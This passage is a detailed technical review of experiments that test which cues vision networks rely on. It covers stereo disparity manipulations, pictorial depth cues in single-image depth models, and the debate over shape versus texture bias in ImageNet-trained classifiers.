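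| Disparity halved | 8.13 | 4.06 | 4 m and 8 m |

Giving a network the same image twice sets disparity to zero, which is itself a depth cue. With parallel cameras, *d* is zero only if *Z* is infinite, so an identical pair indicates that everything is very far away, even a hand in front of the lens. This creates a cue conflict between disparity and everything else in the picture. If the network's estimates get worse, the cause may be the lost information or the false cue. The direction of the errors can help to separate the two, because a false cue should increase the distance estimates, whereas lost information should mainly make them less precise. The stereo test on the driving network has the same ambiguity if the experimenters removed disparity by repeating one image.

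An unrelated second image comes closer to removing the disparity cue than an identical one does, because no shift aligns the two images. But it also makes the input more unusual.

Swapping the two images makes every disparity negative. Negative disparities are normal for eyes that converge on an object, because points in front of the object and points behind it have disparities of opposite signs. Parallel cameras cannot produce a negative disparity for any point in front of them, so a network trained on such pairs has never received one. An experimenter can keep the reversal and avoid these impossible values by also shifting one image sideways. In the example, a shift of 24.38 pixels makes the near and far objects exchange disparities exactly. A network that relies on disparity should then output swapped depths for the two objects.

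An experimenter can also change disparity by degrees. Multiplying all disparities by *k* divides the distances they indicate by *k* but barely changes the individual images. If every disparity is raised by 10 per cent, a network that relied on disparity alone would lower its distance estimates by 9.1 per cent, and one that lowered them by 3 per cent would give disparity a weight of about a third. In a simulator, the experimenter only has to move one camera. With recorded images, the experimenter has to shift the pixels of one image according to their known distances, which leaves gaps wherever the moved camera would have seen something that neither image contains.

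A random-dot stereogram isolates disparity. To make one, an experimenter copies a field of random dots, shifts the dots inside an invisible square by a few pixels in the copy, and fills the gap with new dots. The square can be detected only by comparing the two images, so, as with moving dots, a network that receives only one image should perform at chance.

### Normal, identical and swapped pairs in one network

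Goutcher, Barrington and colleagues (2021), in *Binocular vision supports the development of scene segmentation capabilities*, gave normal, identical and swapped image pairs to a network trained to estimate the distance of every pixel and to segment the scene by labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to. Each computer-generated scene contained 24 scanned fruits, vegetables and toys on a flat disc with a radius of 5.2 metres, and two parallel cameras 6.5 cm apart moved around the disc's edge. They trained the network on 40 scenes with 50 image pairs each and tested it on new scenes.

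The distance scale ran from 0 for the nearest value to 1 for the farthest, so an error of 0.05 is 5 per cent of the range. The depth error is the square root of the mean squared difference between the estimated and true values. For segmentation, Goutcher and colleagues used *d*′, the sensitivity index from the experiment on human motion in depth. Here it compares the hit rate, which is the share of an object's pixels that the network labels correctly, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other objects' pixels that it gives the same label.

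*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones. With the network's average hit rate of 79 per cent and false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, the formula gives 0.81 + 2.75, or about 3.6. Goutcher and colleagues computed *d*′ for each object and then averaged the values, which gave 4.44.

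They also trained several other networks for comparison.

| Network and training | Test images | Depth error | Segmentation *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, normal pairs | Normal pairs | 0.053 | 4.44 |
| The same network | Identical pairs | 0.072 | 4.49 |
| The same network | Swapped pairs | 0.110 | 2.98 |
| Two inputs, identical pairs | Identical pairs | 0.059 | 4.22 |
| The same network | Normal pairs | 0.063 | 4.14 |
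| Two inputs, normal pairs, segmentation task only | Normal pairs | – | 4.25 |
| One input, segmentation task only | Single images | – | 3.34 |

The first three rows concern a single trained network, so they show which cues that network uses. Identical pairs raised its depth error by about a third, and swapped pairs doubled it, so its depth output depends on the differences between the images. It also depends on pictorial cues, the signs of depth that a single picture contains. A network that used only disparity would have placed every object in an identical pair at the far end of the scale, and an error of 0.072 is too low for that to have happened on a large scale.

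The doubled error for swapped pairs is weaker evidence of reversed depth than it seems. Squaring removes the sign of an error, so the measure cannot distinguish reversed depth estimates from blurred ones. Swapping also produced negative disparities, which the network had never encountered. And because the depth branch receives features from the segmentation branches, some of the extra depth error may come from trouble telling objects apart. Goutcher and colleagues conclude only that reversed disparity impairs the estimates without overriding the pictorial cues. They compare this with people, for whom swapped images fully reverse depth only in abstract displays.

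In segmentation, by contrast, the network labelled objects slightly better with identical pairs than with normal ones, but much worse with swapped ones. It therefore doesn't need differences between the images to segment objects, but it is still sensitive to them, since wrong differences make its labelling worse. Goutcher and colleagues suggest that identical pairs have a small advantage because they contain no strips of background visible to only one camera. In normal pairs, these strips appear near the edges of objects, where an object hides background from one camera but not the other, and the network has to assign them to something.

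The retrained network performed the depth task almost as well without disparity. Its error on identical pairs was 0.059, only 0.006 above that of the normally trained network on normal pairs. Removing disparity at test time raised the normally trained network's error by 0.019, so that network relied on disparity more than the task required. The task may have required so little disparity because the scenes showed objects of known size on a flat disc of fixed radius, which provide unusually dependable pictorial cues.

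Goutcher and colleagues' boldest conclusion is that learning with two views helps a network learn to segment single views, perhaps because disparity helps it learn which edges are object borders and which are only surface patterns. They infer this from the one-input network, which reached a *d*′ of 3.34, whereas the network trained on normal pairs reached 4.49 when it received the same image twice.

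The other rows support only a small part of this. The two-input network still reached 4.22 when it learned from identical pairs, which have no disparity. Two-view training therefore accounts for 0.27 of the 1.15 points between 3.34 and 4.49. Goutcher and colleagues attribute part of the remainder to learning depth and segmentation together, but the network that learned segmentation alone from normal pairs reached 4.25, also far above 3.34. Both of these networks had the two-input design, which has 10.9 million adjustable numbers in its full version, against 3.1 million in the one-input network. A two-input network trained on identical pairs for segmentation alone would show how much the design contributes, but the paper does not include one. The significance tests treat images or objects as the sample, so they do not cover differences between training runs.

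### Evidence against a match

Some stereo networks use a less direct method than finding the same feature in both images and measuring the shift. Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, trained a small network with 28 pairs of filters, one in each pair for the left image and one for the right. The network classified patches from natural stereo photographs as near or far, and it was right on 99.2 per cent of new patches. It was also right on 99.93 per cent of random-dot stereograms, which were not in its training data, so disparity alone was sufficient for the task.

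They then made every dot that was light in one image dark in the other. No real object looks like this, so a network that searched for matching features should have found none and scored 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. The trained network was right only 8.83 per cent of the time, so the contrast change reversed its answers, as reversing the disparity would have.

This happened because many of the filters responded most strongly to different patterns in the two images, such as a light patch on the left and a dark one on the right. In natural scenes, a strong mismatch at the near disparity is evidence that the surface is not near, so training had made these filters suppress the "near" output. Dots with opposite contrast at the near disparity produce this mismatch and so suppress "near", which leaves "far" as the stronger output.

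Goncalves and Welchman found that the network, like people, judges depth better when a stereogram mixes light and dark dots than when all the dots are light or all are dark. The same principle explains this advantage, because the mixture produces more mismatches at the wrong disparities, and so more evidence against them. Goncalves and Welchman varied brightness and contrast separately to rule out a simpler explanation, and the advantage remained.

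The result means that a stereo pair with no true matches, which is supposed to contain no disparity, may still push the output in a definite direction. An experimenter who uses an unrelated second image therefore needs to check that it is neutral for the given network, for example by measuring whether the output drifts towards near or far over many such pairs.

### Disparity in the noise

A stereo network matches features that appear in both images, and the experimenter may not know which ones it uses. *Independent Samples, Correlated Variance* (Lin, 2026) describes one that people would hardly notice. Many stereo networks train on computer-generated images, because the graphics program can compute the exact disparity of every pixel. Newer datasets use path tracing, which estimates each pixel's brightness by averaging over random light paths. Some noise always remains, and the program draws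 the paths separately for each camera, so one would not expect the noise to help with matching.

The noise itself is unrelated between the views, but its strength is related, because a spot that is hard to light, such as a corner that receives only reflected light, is noisy from either camera position. Lin rendered 20 indoor scenes 30 times for each camera and computed the variance of every pixel across the 30 versions. The variances in the two views had a correlation of 0.754 when the views were aligned by the true disparity, and 0.360 without the alignment.

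To test whether a network could use this, Lin trained a small one to choose between a patch's true match and a wrong one up to eight pixels away. Given only maps of the variance, it chose correctly 78.8 per cent of the time on scenes outside its training set, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When Lin cut one view's map into blocks and shuffled them, accuracy fell to chance.

That test isolated the cue, and it used 30 renderings where real training data has one. In a more realistic test, networks received ordinary images, with both scene and noise, but with the noise of the right image shuffled in blocks. Two normally trained networks lost 2.98 and 3.61 percentage points. Shuffled noise might make images harder in general, so Lin also tested two networks trained on images with shuffled noise, which lost 0.88 and 0.91 points. Subtracting the second pair's average loss from the first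 pair's leaves 2.40 points as the effect of the cue, which was positive in all six test scenes.

As a control, Lin also paired renderings of the left view with different renderings of the right view. This disturbs the noise but not the pattern of its strength. A separate network trained to tell altered pairs from normal ones could not detect this change, though it easily detected the block shuffling.

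The effect is small, and Lin did not test any stereo networks in practical use, most of which were trained on older datasets without path-tracing noise. Lin argues that the cue would be of little use with real cameras, because their noise depends mainly on pixel brightness and so adds no further information. This argument rests on a standard model of camera sensors, not on measurements of real stereo pairs. If it holds, a network could pass every disparity test on rendered images, including swapping and rescaling, while relying partly on matches that real images lack.

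### When disparity and the picture disagree

The two images given to a stereo network also contain pictorial cues. Testing whether these cues or disparity influence the network more requires scenes where the two indicate different distances. Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues (2024), in *Stereo Anywhere*, collected 26 such scenes in a data set called MonoTrap. The scenes contain flat patterns that create an illusion of depth, such as an apparent hole in a wall or floor, or an apparent pane of glass with things behind it. Pictorial cues indicate the illusory depth, while disparity indicates the flat surface. A laser scanner measured the true distances.

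The comparison included two models that estimate depth from one image, Depth Anything v2 and DepthPro, and two that use stereo pairs, RAFT-Stereo and Stereo Anywhere. Stereo Anywhere extends RAFT-Stereo, an established stereo network, with depth maps that Depth Anything v2 produces from the left and right images separately.

| Model | Input | Average relative error | Pixels within 5% of the true distance |
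|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything v2 | One image | 27.9% | 19.4% |
| DepthPro | One image | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 5.0% | 77.1% |
| Stereo Anywhere | Stereo pair | 3.5% | 80.3% |

Single-image models often give depth without an absolute scale, so Bartolomei and colleagues scaled and shifted the models' output to fit the true distances. The table gives the results from a fitting method that ignores outliers. With an ordinary least-squares fit, the errors were 53.5 and 47.8 per cent, because the illusion distorted the fit for the whole image. The size of the errors depends heavily on the fitting method, but both models did badly with either one.

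Stereo Anywhere is the most informative case. It received depth maps from Depth Anything v2, which the illusions had fooled, and still had a lower error than RAFT-Stereo, so it must have given the single-image estimate little weight in these scenes. Its training encouraged this, because Bartolomei and colleagues deliberately corrupted sometimes the stereo matches and sometimes the single-image estimate in parts of the image, so that the network had to learn when to rely on each.

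Mirrors and glass create the opposite conflict. A mirror works like a window onto a second room, so its disparity corresponds to a distance behind the glass, while the frame and surroundings show a flat surface. On Booster, a collection of indoor scenes with many such materials, RAFT-Stereo had a disparity error above 2 pixels on 17.8 per cent of pixels, and Stereo Anywhere on 9.0 per cent. Here the pictorial estimate prevailed more often. This results partly from a hand-designed rule that discards matches behind a surface when the single-image estimate confidently places the surface nearer. The weight Stereo Anywhere gives to disparity therefore depends on the scene, as it does for people when one cue becomes less reliable.

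The weight a network gives to disparity can't be calculated from its average error alone. Suppose a wall is 2 metres away and the hole painted on it seems to be 3 metres away. If a network estimates 2.1 metres, and its estimate is a weighted average of the two distances, disparity has a weight of 0.9. Another network might estimate 1.9 metres, an equally large error but in the opposite direction from the illusion. RAFT-Stereo's average error of 5 per cent could include both kinds of error. Photographing each wall with and without the pattern would separate the errors caused by the illusion from the others.

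### Position or size in a single image

A network that receives only one image has to estimate distance from pictorial cues. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) investigated which of these cues four networks used on KITTI, a collection of images from a camera on a moving car. The networks had learned from stereo pairs, from video, or partly from measured distances. The researchers expected two cues to matter, each with its own formula for distance.

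The first is apparent size. An object with a true height *H* that is *h* pixels tall in the image is at distance

*Z* = *fH*/*h*

The second is vertical position. On a flat road, the place where an object touches the ground moves up towards the horizon as the object gets farther away. If the camera is at height *Y* above the road and the contact point is *p* pixels below the horizon, then

*Z* = *fY*/*p*

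The first formula requires knowing what the object is and how tall such objects are. The second works for any object, but only on flat ground and with a known camera position. In ordinary images, the two formulas give the same distance. With *f* = 500 pixels, a camera 1.5 metres above the road and a car 1.5 metres tall, a car at 10 metres is 75 pixels tall and touches the road 75 pixels below the horizon. At 20 metres, both values are 37.5 pixels.

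Van Dijk and de Croon separated the cues by cutting cars and a few other objects out of KITTI images and pasting them into free spaces in others. They simulated moving each object farther away, in steps of a tenth of its original distance, up to three times that distance. In the first set of images, position and size both changed as they would in reality. In the second, the object moved up the image but kept its size, and in the third it shrank in place. They took the estimated depth from the flat front or rear of the vehicle, since the estimated length of the whole car might depend on its size.

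When both cues changed, three of the four networks tracked the distance well, which shows that pasting alone did not disrupt their estimates. The fourth overestimated the distance. When only position changed, all four roughly tracked the distance, though three overestimated it slightly and one underestimated it. When only size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed. In the example above, a car that shrinks to 37.5 pixels without moving should be at 20 metres based on its size and 10 metres based on its position, and the networks would estimate 10 metres.

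The networks can therefore estimate depth from vertical position alone, but not from apparent size alone. Van Dijk and de Croon's summary that the networks ignore size slightly overstates the results. Without the correct size, the estimates became biased, and those of MonoDepth, the network they studied most closely, also became more variable. Size seems to have had some effect when position changed, though it had none when position stayed fixed, so giving each cue a single weight for all images would miss this difference.

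Using vertical position requires knowing where the horizon is. When a car brakes, its nose dips and the whole scene moves up in the image. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated this by cropping images at different heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, and measured how far the horizon moved in the estimated depth map. All four networks detected the shift but underestimated it. MonoDepth's slope was 0.71, where 1 means full correction and 0 means the network assumes a fixed camera. Natural variation in unaltered KITTI images gave a similar slope of 0.60.

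The remaining error affects distances. Suppose the window moves so that everything appears 30 pixels lower. The car at 10 metres now touches the road 105 pixels below the horizon's usual position. Without any correction for the shift, a network would place the car at 750/105, or 7.1 metres. If MonoDepth corrected the car's position by the same 71 per cent as it corrected the horizon, its estimate would be about 9 metres. Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that the estimated disparities of obstacles change with such shifts. They suspect that the cause is either the lack of variety in KITTI, where the camera is always mounted in the same place on the car, or a property of convolutional networks, which treat a pattern the same way when its position changes but not when its size changes.

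### The shadow under the car

MonoDepth's depth map showed empty road where van Dijk and de Croon had pasted a refrigerator and a dog into the scene, although the position formula should work for anything that stands on the road. Colour did not explain the failure, since converting the images to grey only raised the average relative error from 0.124 to 0.130. Replacing every object's surface with the flat average colour of its class raised it to 0.244, so variations in brightness within and between objects mattered.

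When the experimenters next removed the interior of a car, MonoDepth still filled in the whole shape, but it detected only two thin upright strips when they removed the bottom edge. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow underneath, so they varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge over 60 backgrounds. With a black edge at least 13 pixels thick, MonoDepth's distance estimate came within 10 per cent of its estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not have this effect, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. When they added a black shadow to the refrigerator and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it cut off the refrigerator at the gap between its doors.

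Van Dijk and de Croon started with a list of cues from the literature on human vision. The list did not include a dark strip at the bottom of an object, and they found this cue only because the position cue failed on objects where it should have worked. A driver could not have predicted from MonoDepth's accuracy on KITTI that the network might miss an obstacle without a shadow.

### Newer depth models

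*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (2023) repeats the experiments on DPT, a newer network, with partly different results. DPT is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and can relate each patch to all the others. It still relied on the contact point, but less than MonoDepth did. Correct size made its estimates more accurate, but changing size alone still did not produce the right increase in distance. DPT also corrected better for camera tilt and detected the refrigerator without a shadow. Before training on KITTI, however, it had learned from much more varied images, taken with many cameras, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of its design from those of its training data. Training on images from varied cameras would by itself make a fixed horizon a poor cue and reward the network for finding the real one.

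Studies have since covered many more models, but with other methods. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 large vision models on six tasks, each linked to a depth cue that people use. The tasks included finding the horizon, matching shadows to objects, and deciding which of two objects is larger in reality. They left each model unchanged and trained a small decoder on its activations. Depth Anything v2 had the best average. DINOv2, which learned from images without any depth information, was among the top five.

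Models that did better on these tasks also tended to give better depth estimates. Differences in general model quality do not easily explain this, because scores on the same tasks correlated only weakly with accuracy in naming objects. But a model does not necessarily use every cue that a decoder can read from it, and Danier and colleagues say only that models may use the cues.

They then trained models further on the six tasks, which came closer to testing whether the models use the cues. This training alone did not help DINOv2, whose accuracy on indoor depth fell from 87.8 to 87.1 per cent. When a decoder received the old and new activations together, accuracy rose to 88.5 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent when random numbers replaced the new activations. The further training therefore added something useful for depth, but a gain of less than one point does not show which of the six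 cues was responsible, or whether the original model had used any of them.

Another approach is to compare a model's mistakes with people's. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, asked about 3,000 people to judge distances in metres at 16 points in each of some 1,300 photographs, half from KITTI and half of indoor scenes. They compared the judgments with estimates from 69 single-image models. So that a model would not score well just for being accurate, they used a partial correlation, which measures how much two sets of estimates agree beyond what the true distances explain.

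Two halves of the human group agreed closely by this measure, at 0.94 for KITTI and 0.96 indoors, so people's errors are highly systematic. Most models' errors resembled people's to some degree, but always less than people's errors resembled each other's. The models with the most human-like errors had intermediate accuracy, while the most accurate models made errors similar to one another's and different from people's. A model's resemblance to people on one set of photographs correlated weakly, at 0.28, with its resemblance on the other.

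People tend to judge things low in the picture to be nearer than they are, and the models reproduced this error less consistently. They may still use vertical position just as much, because an error pattern shows only the cues that a model weights wrongly for the scene at hand. On a flat road with a level camera, for example, a network that computes distance only from the point where an object touches the ground makes no error, so its errors cannot reveal the cue. Kubota and Fukiage note that models may reproduce human errors while relying on different cues, and they call for controlled manipulations of the cues. For vertical position, that means repeating van Dijk and de Croon's pasted-car experiment on newer models trained on far more varied images.

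## Separating shape, texture and colour

Disparity, position and size are numbers, so an experimenter can change one of them by a known amount. Shape and texture are harder to separate, because both consist of edges and patches of brightness. Experimenters have to decide which of these count as shape and which as texture, and researchers who made different choices have reached opposite conclusions about the same type of network.

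### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by their shape or their texture. They first removed cues from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, either by filling the objects with black or by keeping only the edges. People recognised these pictures much better than the networks did. But the networks had not been trained on such pictures, which could by itself explain their errors.

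They therefore turned to cue conflict. They made their images by style transfer, which combines the content of one picture with the texture of another. The method runs pictures through a trained network and compares the activations. If *a*ᵢ(*p*) is the activation of filter *i* at position *p*, the new image should have roughly the same activations as the content picture at every position. From the texture picture it only has to match the sums

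*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *a*ᵢ(*p*) *a*ⱼ(*p*)

A large *G*ᵢⱼ means that filters *i* and *j* tend to respond in the same places. The sums preserve which small patterns occur together but not how they are arranged across the picture. A program adjusts the pixels until the image meets both requirements as well as possible. Given a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, it produces an image of a cat covered in elephant skin.

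The texture pictures came from the same 16 categories as the objects. For animals, they showed skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so Geirhos and colleagues used a picture of many bottles side by side. They defined texture as anything with the same statistics across the picture, so a texture can contain small shapes. They made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and excluded the 80 with matching categories from the analysis.

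Ten people viewed each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent matched the shape. The figure was lower for four networks then in common use: 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

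They traced the bias to the training images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave the shape answer 81 per cent of the time. They also tested networks that can only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide. Such a network had the right category among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones when it was trained and tested on those. Small patches are therefore enough for much of the ordinary task, so training on it does little to make a network learn larger features.

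### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The percentages above are values of the shape bias, which many later studies adopted. If a network gives *S* answers that match the shape and *T* that match the texture, then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

The shape bias formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network gives 200 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 500 others on 1,000 images, while a second gives 40, 60 and 900. Both have a shape bias of 0.4, although the first recognised one of the two cues in half the images and the second in only a tenth.

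A change in the score is just as ambiguous, because the score can rise when a network gets better at recognising shape or worse at recognising texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported shape and texture answers separately, so we can calculate the share that matched neither. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet-50.

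| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Central crops only | 16.3% | 41.1% | 42.6% | 28.4% |
| Half reduced to their edges | 12.8% | 38.9% | 48.3% | 24.8% |
| Larger crops, with blur, noise and altered colours, and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |

Training on edges raised the shape bias by 5.3 percentage points but the share of shape answers by only 1.1. If the share of texture answers had stayed at 48.4 per cent, the shape bias would have been 20.9 per cent, so most of the increase in shape bias came from the network no longer recognising some textures. In the last row, by contrast, the share of shape answers more than tripled.

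Random cropping during training may be one source of the texture bias. Standard training uses crops that can be as small as 8 per cent of the photograph. Such a small crop often cuts off most of an object's outline but keeps some of its surface, which makes texture the more dependable cue.

Hermann and colleagues also found that the networks registered more information about shape than their answers reflected, since a decoder could extract it from the later layers. Shape is also not especially hard for such networks to learn. When the researchers trained new networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

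### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original finding. It argues that the transferred texture in the cue-conflict images brings colour and pieces of outline with it. The texture also covers the background, not just the object, so a network that adds up evidence from all over the image receives more texture than shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

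Burgert and colleagues instead suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid of square patches and shuffle them. A 3 by 3 grid is meant to disrupt the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid is meant to disrupt the shape of parts as well. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour, they convert the image to greyscale.

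They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, using written category names instead of the icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and CLIP is a transformer that learned from images with captions.

| Observer | Shape, 3 × 3 | Shape, 6 × 6 | Texture | Colour |
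|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four fifths of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but little more than a quarter after the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape (the shape of parts) and that better training reduces this reliance.

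Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring rule. A network's answer counted as correct only if its probability exceeded 0.5, so a network that gave the right category a probability of 0.4 and every other category less was marked wrong. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, the score after the finer shuffling rose from 27.6 to 36.1 per cent for the basic ResNet-50 and from 64.7 to 74.8 per cent for ConvNeXtV2, which is close to the score for people. The order of the cues did not change with the scoring rule.

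The manipulations also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture survived by contrast in small windows and fine detail, and how much shape survived by the similarity of edges. The bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the texture signal and reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 20 per cent, while the finer shuffling left 18 per cent of the shape signal and reduced accuracy by 72 per cent. Dividing each loss by the share of the signal removed gives 0.43 for texture and 0.88 for shape, so shape still matters more by this measure. This assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the signal removed, which the study does not establish.

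Shuffling also adds artificial edges where patches meet. Burgert and colleagues capped their texture measures at 100 per cent of the original signal, so the measures cannot reflect these added edges. They mention among their limitations that the new edges may cause some of the damage attributed to lost shape.

Even so, the shuffling results are hard to explain if ResNet-50 used texture alone. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the patches were about 75 pixels across in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. Most textures would survive in a 37-pixel patch. The sharp drop between the two grids suggests that the network used structures that fit in the larger patches but not the smaller ones, such as an animal's head. This is consistent with the success of networks limited to 9-pixel patches, which shows only that tiny patches are sufficient for a network trained to use nothing else.

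The two studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues count a single bottle in it as a local shape. A network that responds to individual bottles could therefore be classed as texture-biased in one study and as reliant on local shape in the other. Manipulating bands of spatial frequency avoids this disagreement because a band has exact limits, but a band does not correspond neatly to either shape or texture.

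Dependence on texture also varies with the task. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, many of which are breeds of dog, ResNet-50 kept on average only 62 per cent of its accuracy after the bilateral filter and 24 per cent after the finer shuffling. Shuffling did more harm than the filter in 88 per cent of the categories, with exceptions including zebras, spider's webs and guacamole. Networks of the same design depended more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained them on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite photographs. A general statement about the cues that convolutional networks use is therefore unlikely to be true.

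### Whether the texture is recognisable

A cue conflict measures preference fairly only if an observer could recognise either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement by Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the original cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

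If raters had used all 16 categories equally often, chance agreement would be 1/16, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two raters agreed on the texture about a third of the time. At most about 58 per cent of their answers could then have been right, because more accurate raters would have agreed more often. Some of the preference for shape that Geirhos and colleagues found in people may therefore have arisen because people could not identify the textures. In one of their control experiments, people had to ignore the shape and name the texture. They still gave many shape answers, which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that shape is hard to ignore, but people would also have given shape answers if they could not recognise the texture.

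Kim and colleagues also criticise the usual scoring because it considers only the experiment's 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000. Across a set of convolutional networks, average accuracy on the cue-conflict images was 20 per cent for shape and 30 per cent for texture with 16 categories, but 4 and 21 per cent with all 1,000. Applying the shape-bias formula to these averages gives 40 per cent with 16 categories and 16 per cent with 1,000. The choice of categories can thus change the score as much as a change of network does.

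Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue in its own image. It contains 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten of the categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. Kappa was 0.98 for the shapes and 0.80 for the textures. A network ranks all its categories by score, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right category:

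sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of images and *r*ᵢ the rank for image *i*. If the right category comes first, second and hundredth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Each network receives separate values for shape and texture, so a loss in one can no longer pass for a gain in the other.

The two tests gave different results for networks whose weights Kim and colleagues rounded to fewer and fewer bits. As the rounding became coarser, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell and the preference for shape on the cue-conflict images rose, but sensitivity to both cues fell on the new test. Training against adversarial changes raised the preference for shape on the cue-conflict images more than training methods designed for that purpose, but it increased sensitivity to neither cue on the new test.

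One drawback of REFINED-BIAS is that it compares the shapes of some objects with the textures of others. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. A value near 0.5 means the network recognised the chosen shapes about as well as the chosen textures, and it would be higher with harder shapes or easier textures. Because the test isolates cues, it also cannot show which one a network would follow if both were present. Kim and colleagues defend the test partly because its results match their expectations about each training method, which is weak support where those expectations are uncertain.

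### Ignoring texture without seeing the whole

A network that stops following texture does not necessarily start to use the overall shape of objects. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?* with 2,400 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they generated two versions with the same local patterns in a different arrangement, by adjusting random noise until the sums *G*ᵢⱼ matched those of the original. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three images. A network's answer was the image whose last-layer activations differed most from those of the other two.

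| Observer | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs only | 52.6% |
| ViT-B (transformer), trained to name objects | 54.8% |
| ViT-B, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 93.7% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The network trained on repainted photographs had by far the highest shape bias of the ResNet-50 versions that Geirhos and colleagues tested, but it did worse here than the ordinary version. Wen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use local details that survive a change of style, such as an owl's eye. They support this with heat maps, which are subject to the usual doubts about whether they show what a network uses.

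Further training experiments also indicate that resisting a change of style and detecting a change of arrangement are separate skills. Adding some repainted images to ResNet-50's ordinary training images doubled its accuracy on repainted photographs, from 26.1 to 52.2 per cent, but raised its score on the odd-one-out task only from 69.4 to 73.3 per cent. Training it to tell rearranged images from originals raised that score to 98.6 per cent, but its accuracy on repainted photographs was slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 24.9 per cent. With both kinds of training, the network did well on both tests.

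It is less certain that the second skill is seeing the overall shape. The right answer was always the only real photograph, and the same program produced the other two images, so a network could find the photograph by detecting traces of that program in the others. This might explain how one network did better than people. A network trained on repainted images might do badly because it had learned to ignore such traces. The task also measures differences between activations, so it shows that a network registers the arrangement, but not that the network uses it to name objects.

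### Preference and dependence

The first two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because one measures which cue a network prefers when cues conflict, and the other measures how much the network depends on a cue when that cue is suppressed. For example, a network could add 1 point to a category's score if the shape fits and 2 points if the texture fits, then choose the category with the highest score. An ordinary cat scores 3 for "cat" and 0 for every other category. It still scores 1 without its texture and 2 without its shape, so the network chooses "cat" either way and does not depend on either cue. But if the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" gets 2 points and "cat" gets 1, so the network prefers texture whenever the two cues conflict.

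A network can also favour shape over texture and still fail when texture is missing. Suppose shape is worth 2 points and texture 1, and an answer counts only if it scores at least 2.5, much like the probability threshold that Burgert and colleagues used. This network goes by shape when forced to choose between the two, but shape alone scores only 2, so its answer doesn't count when texture is removed.

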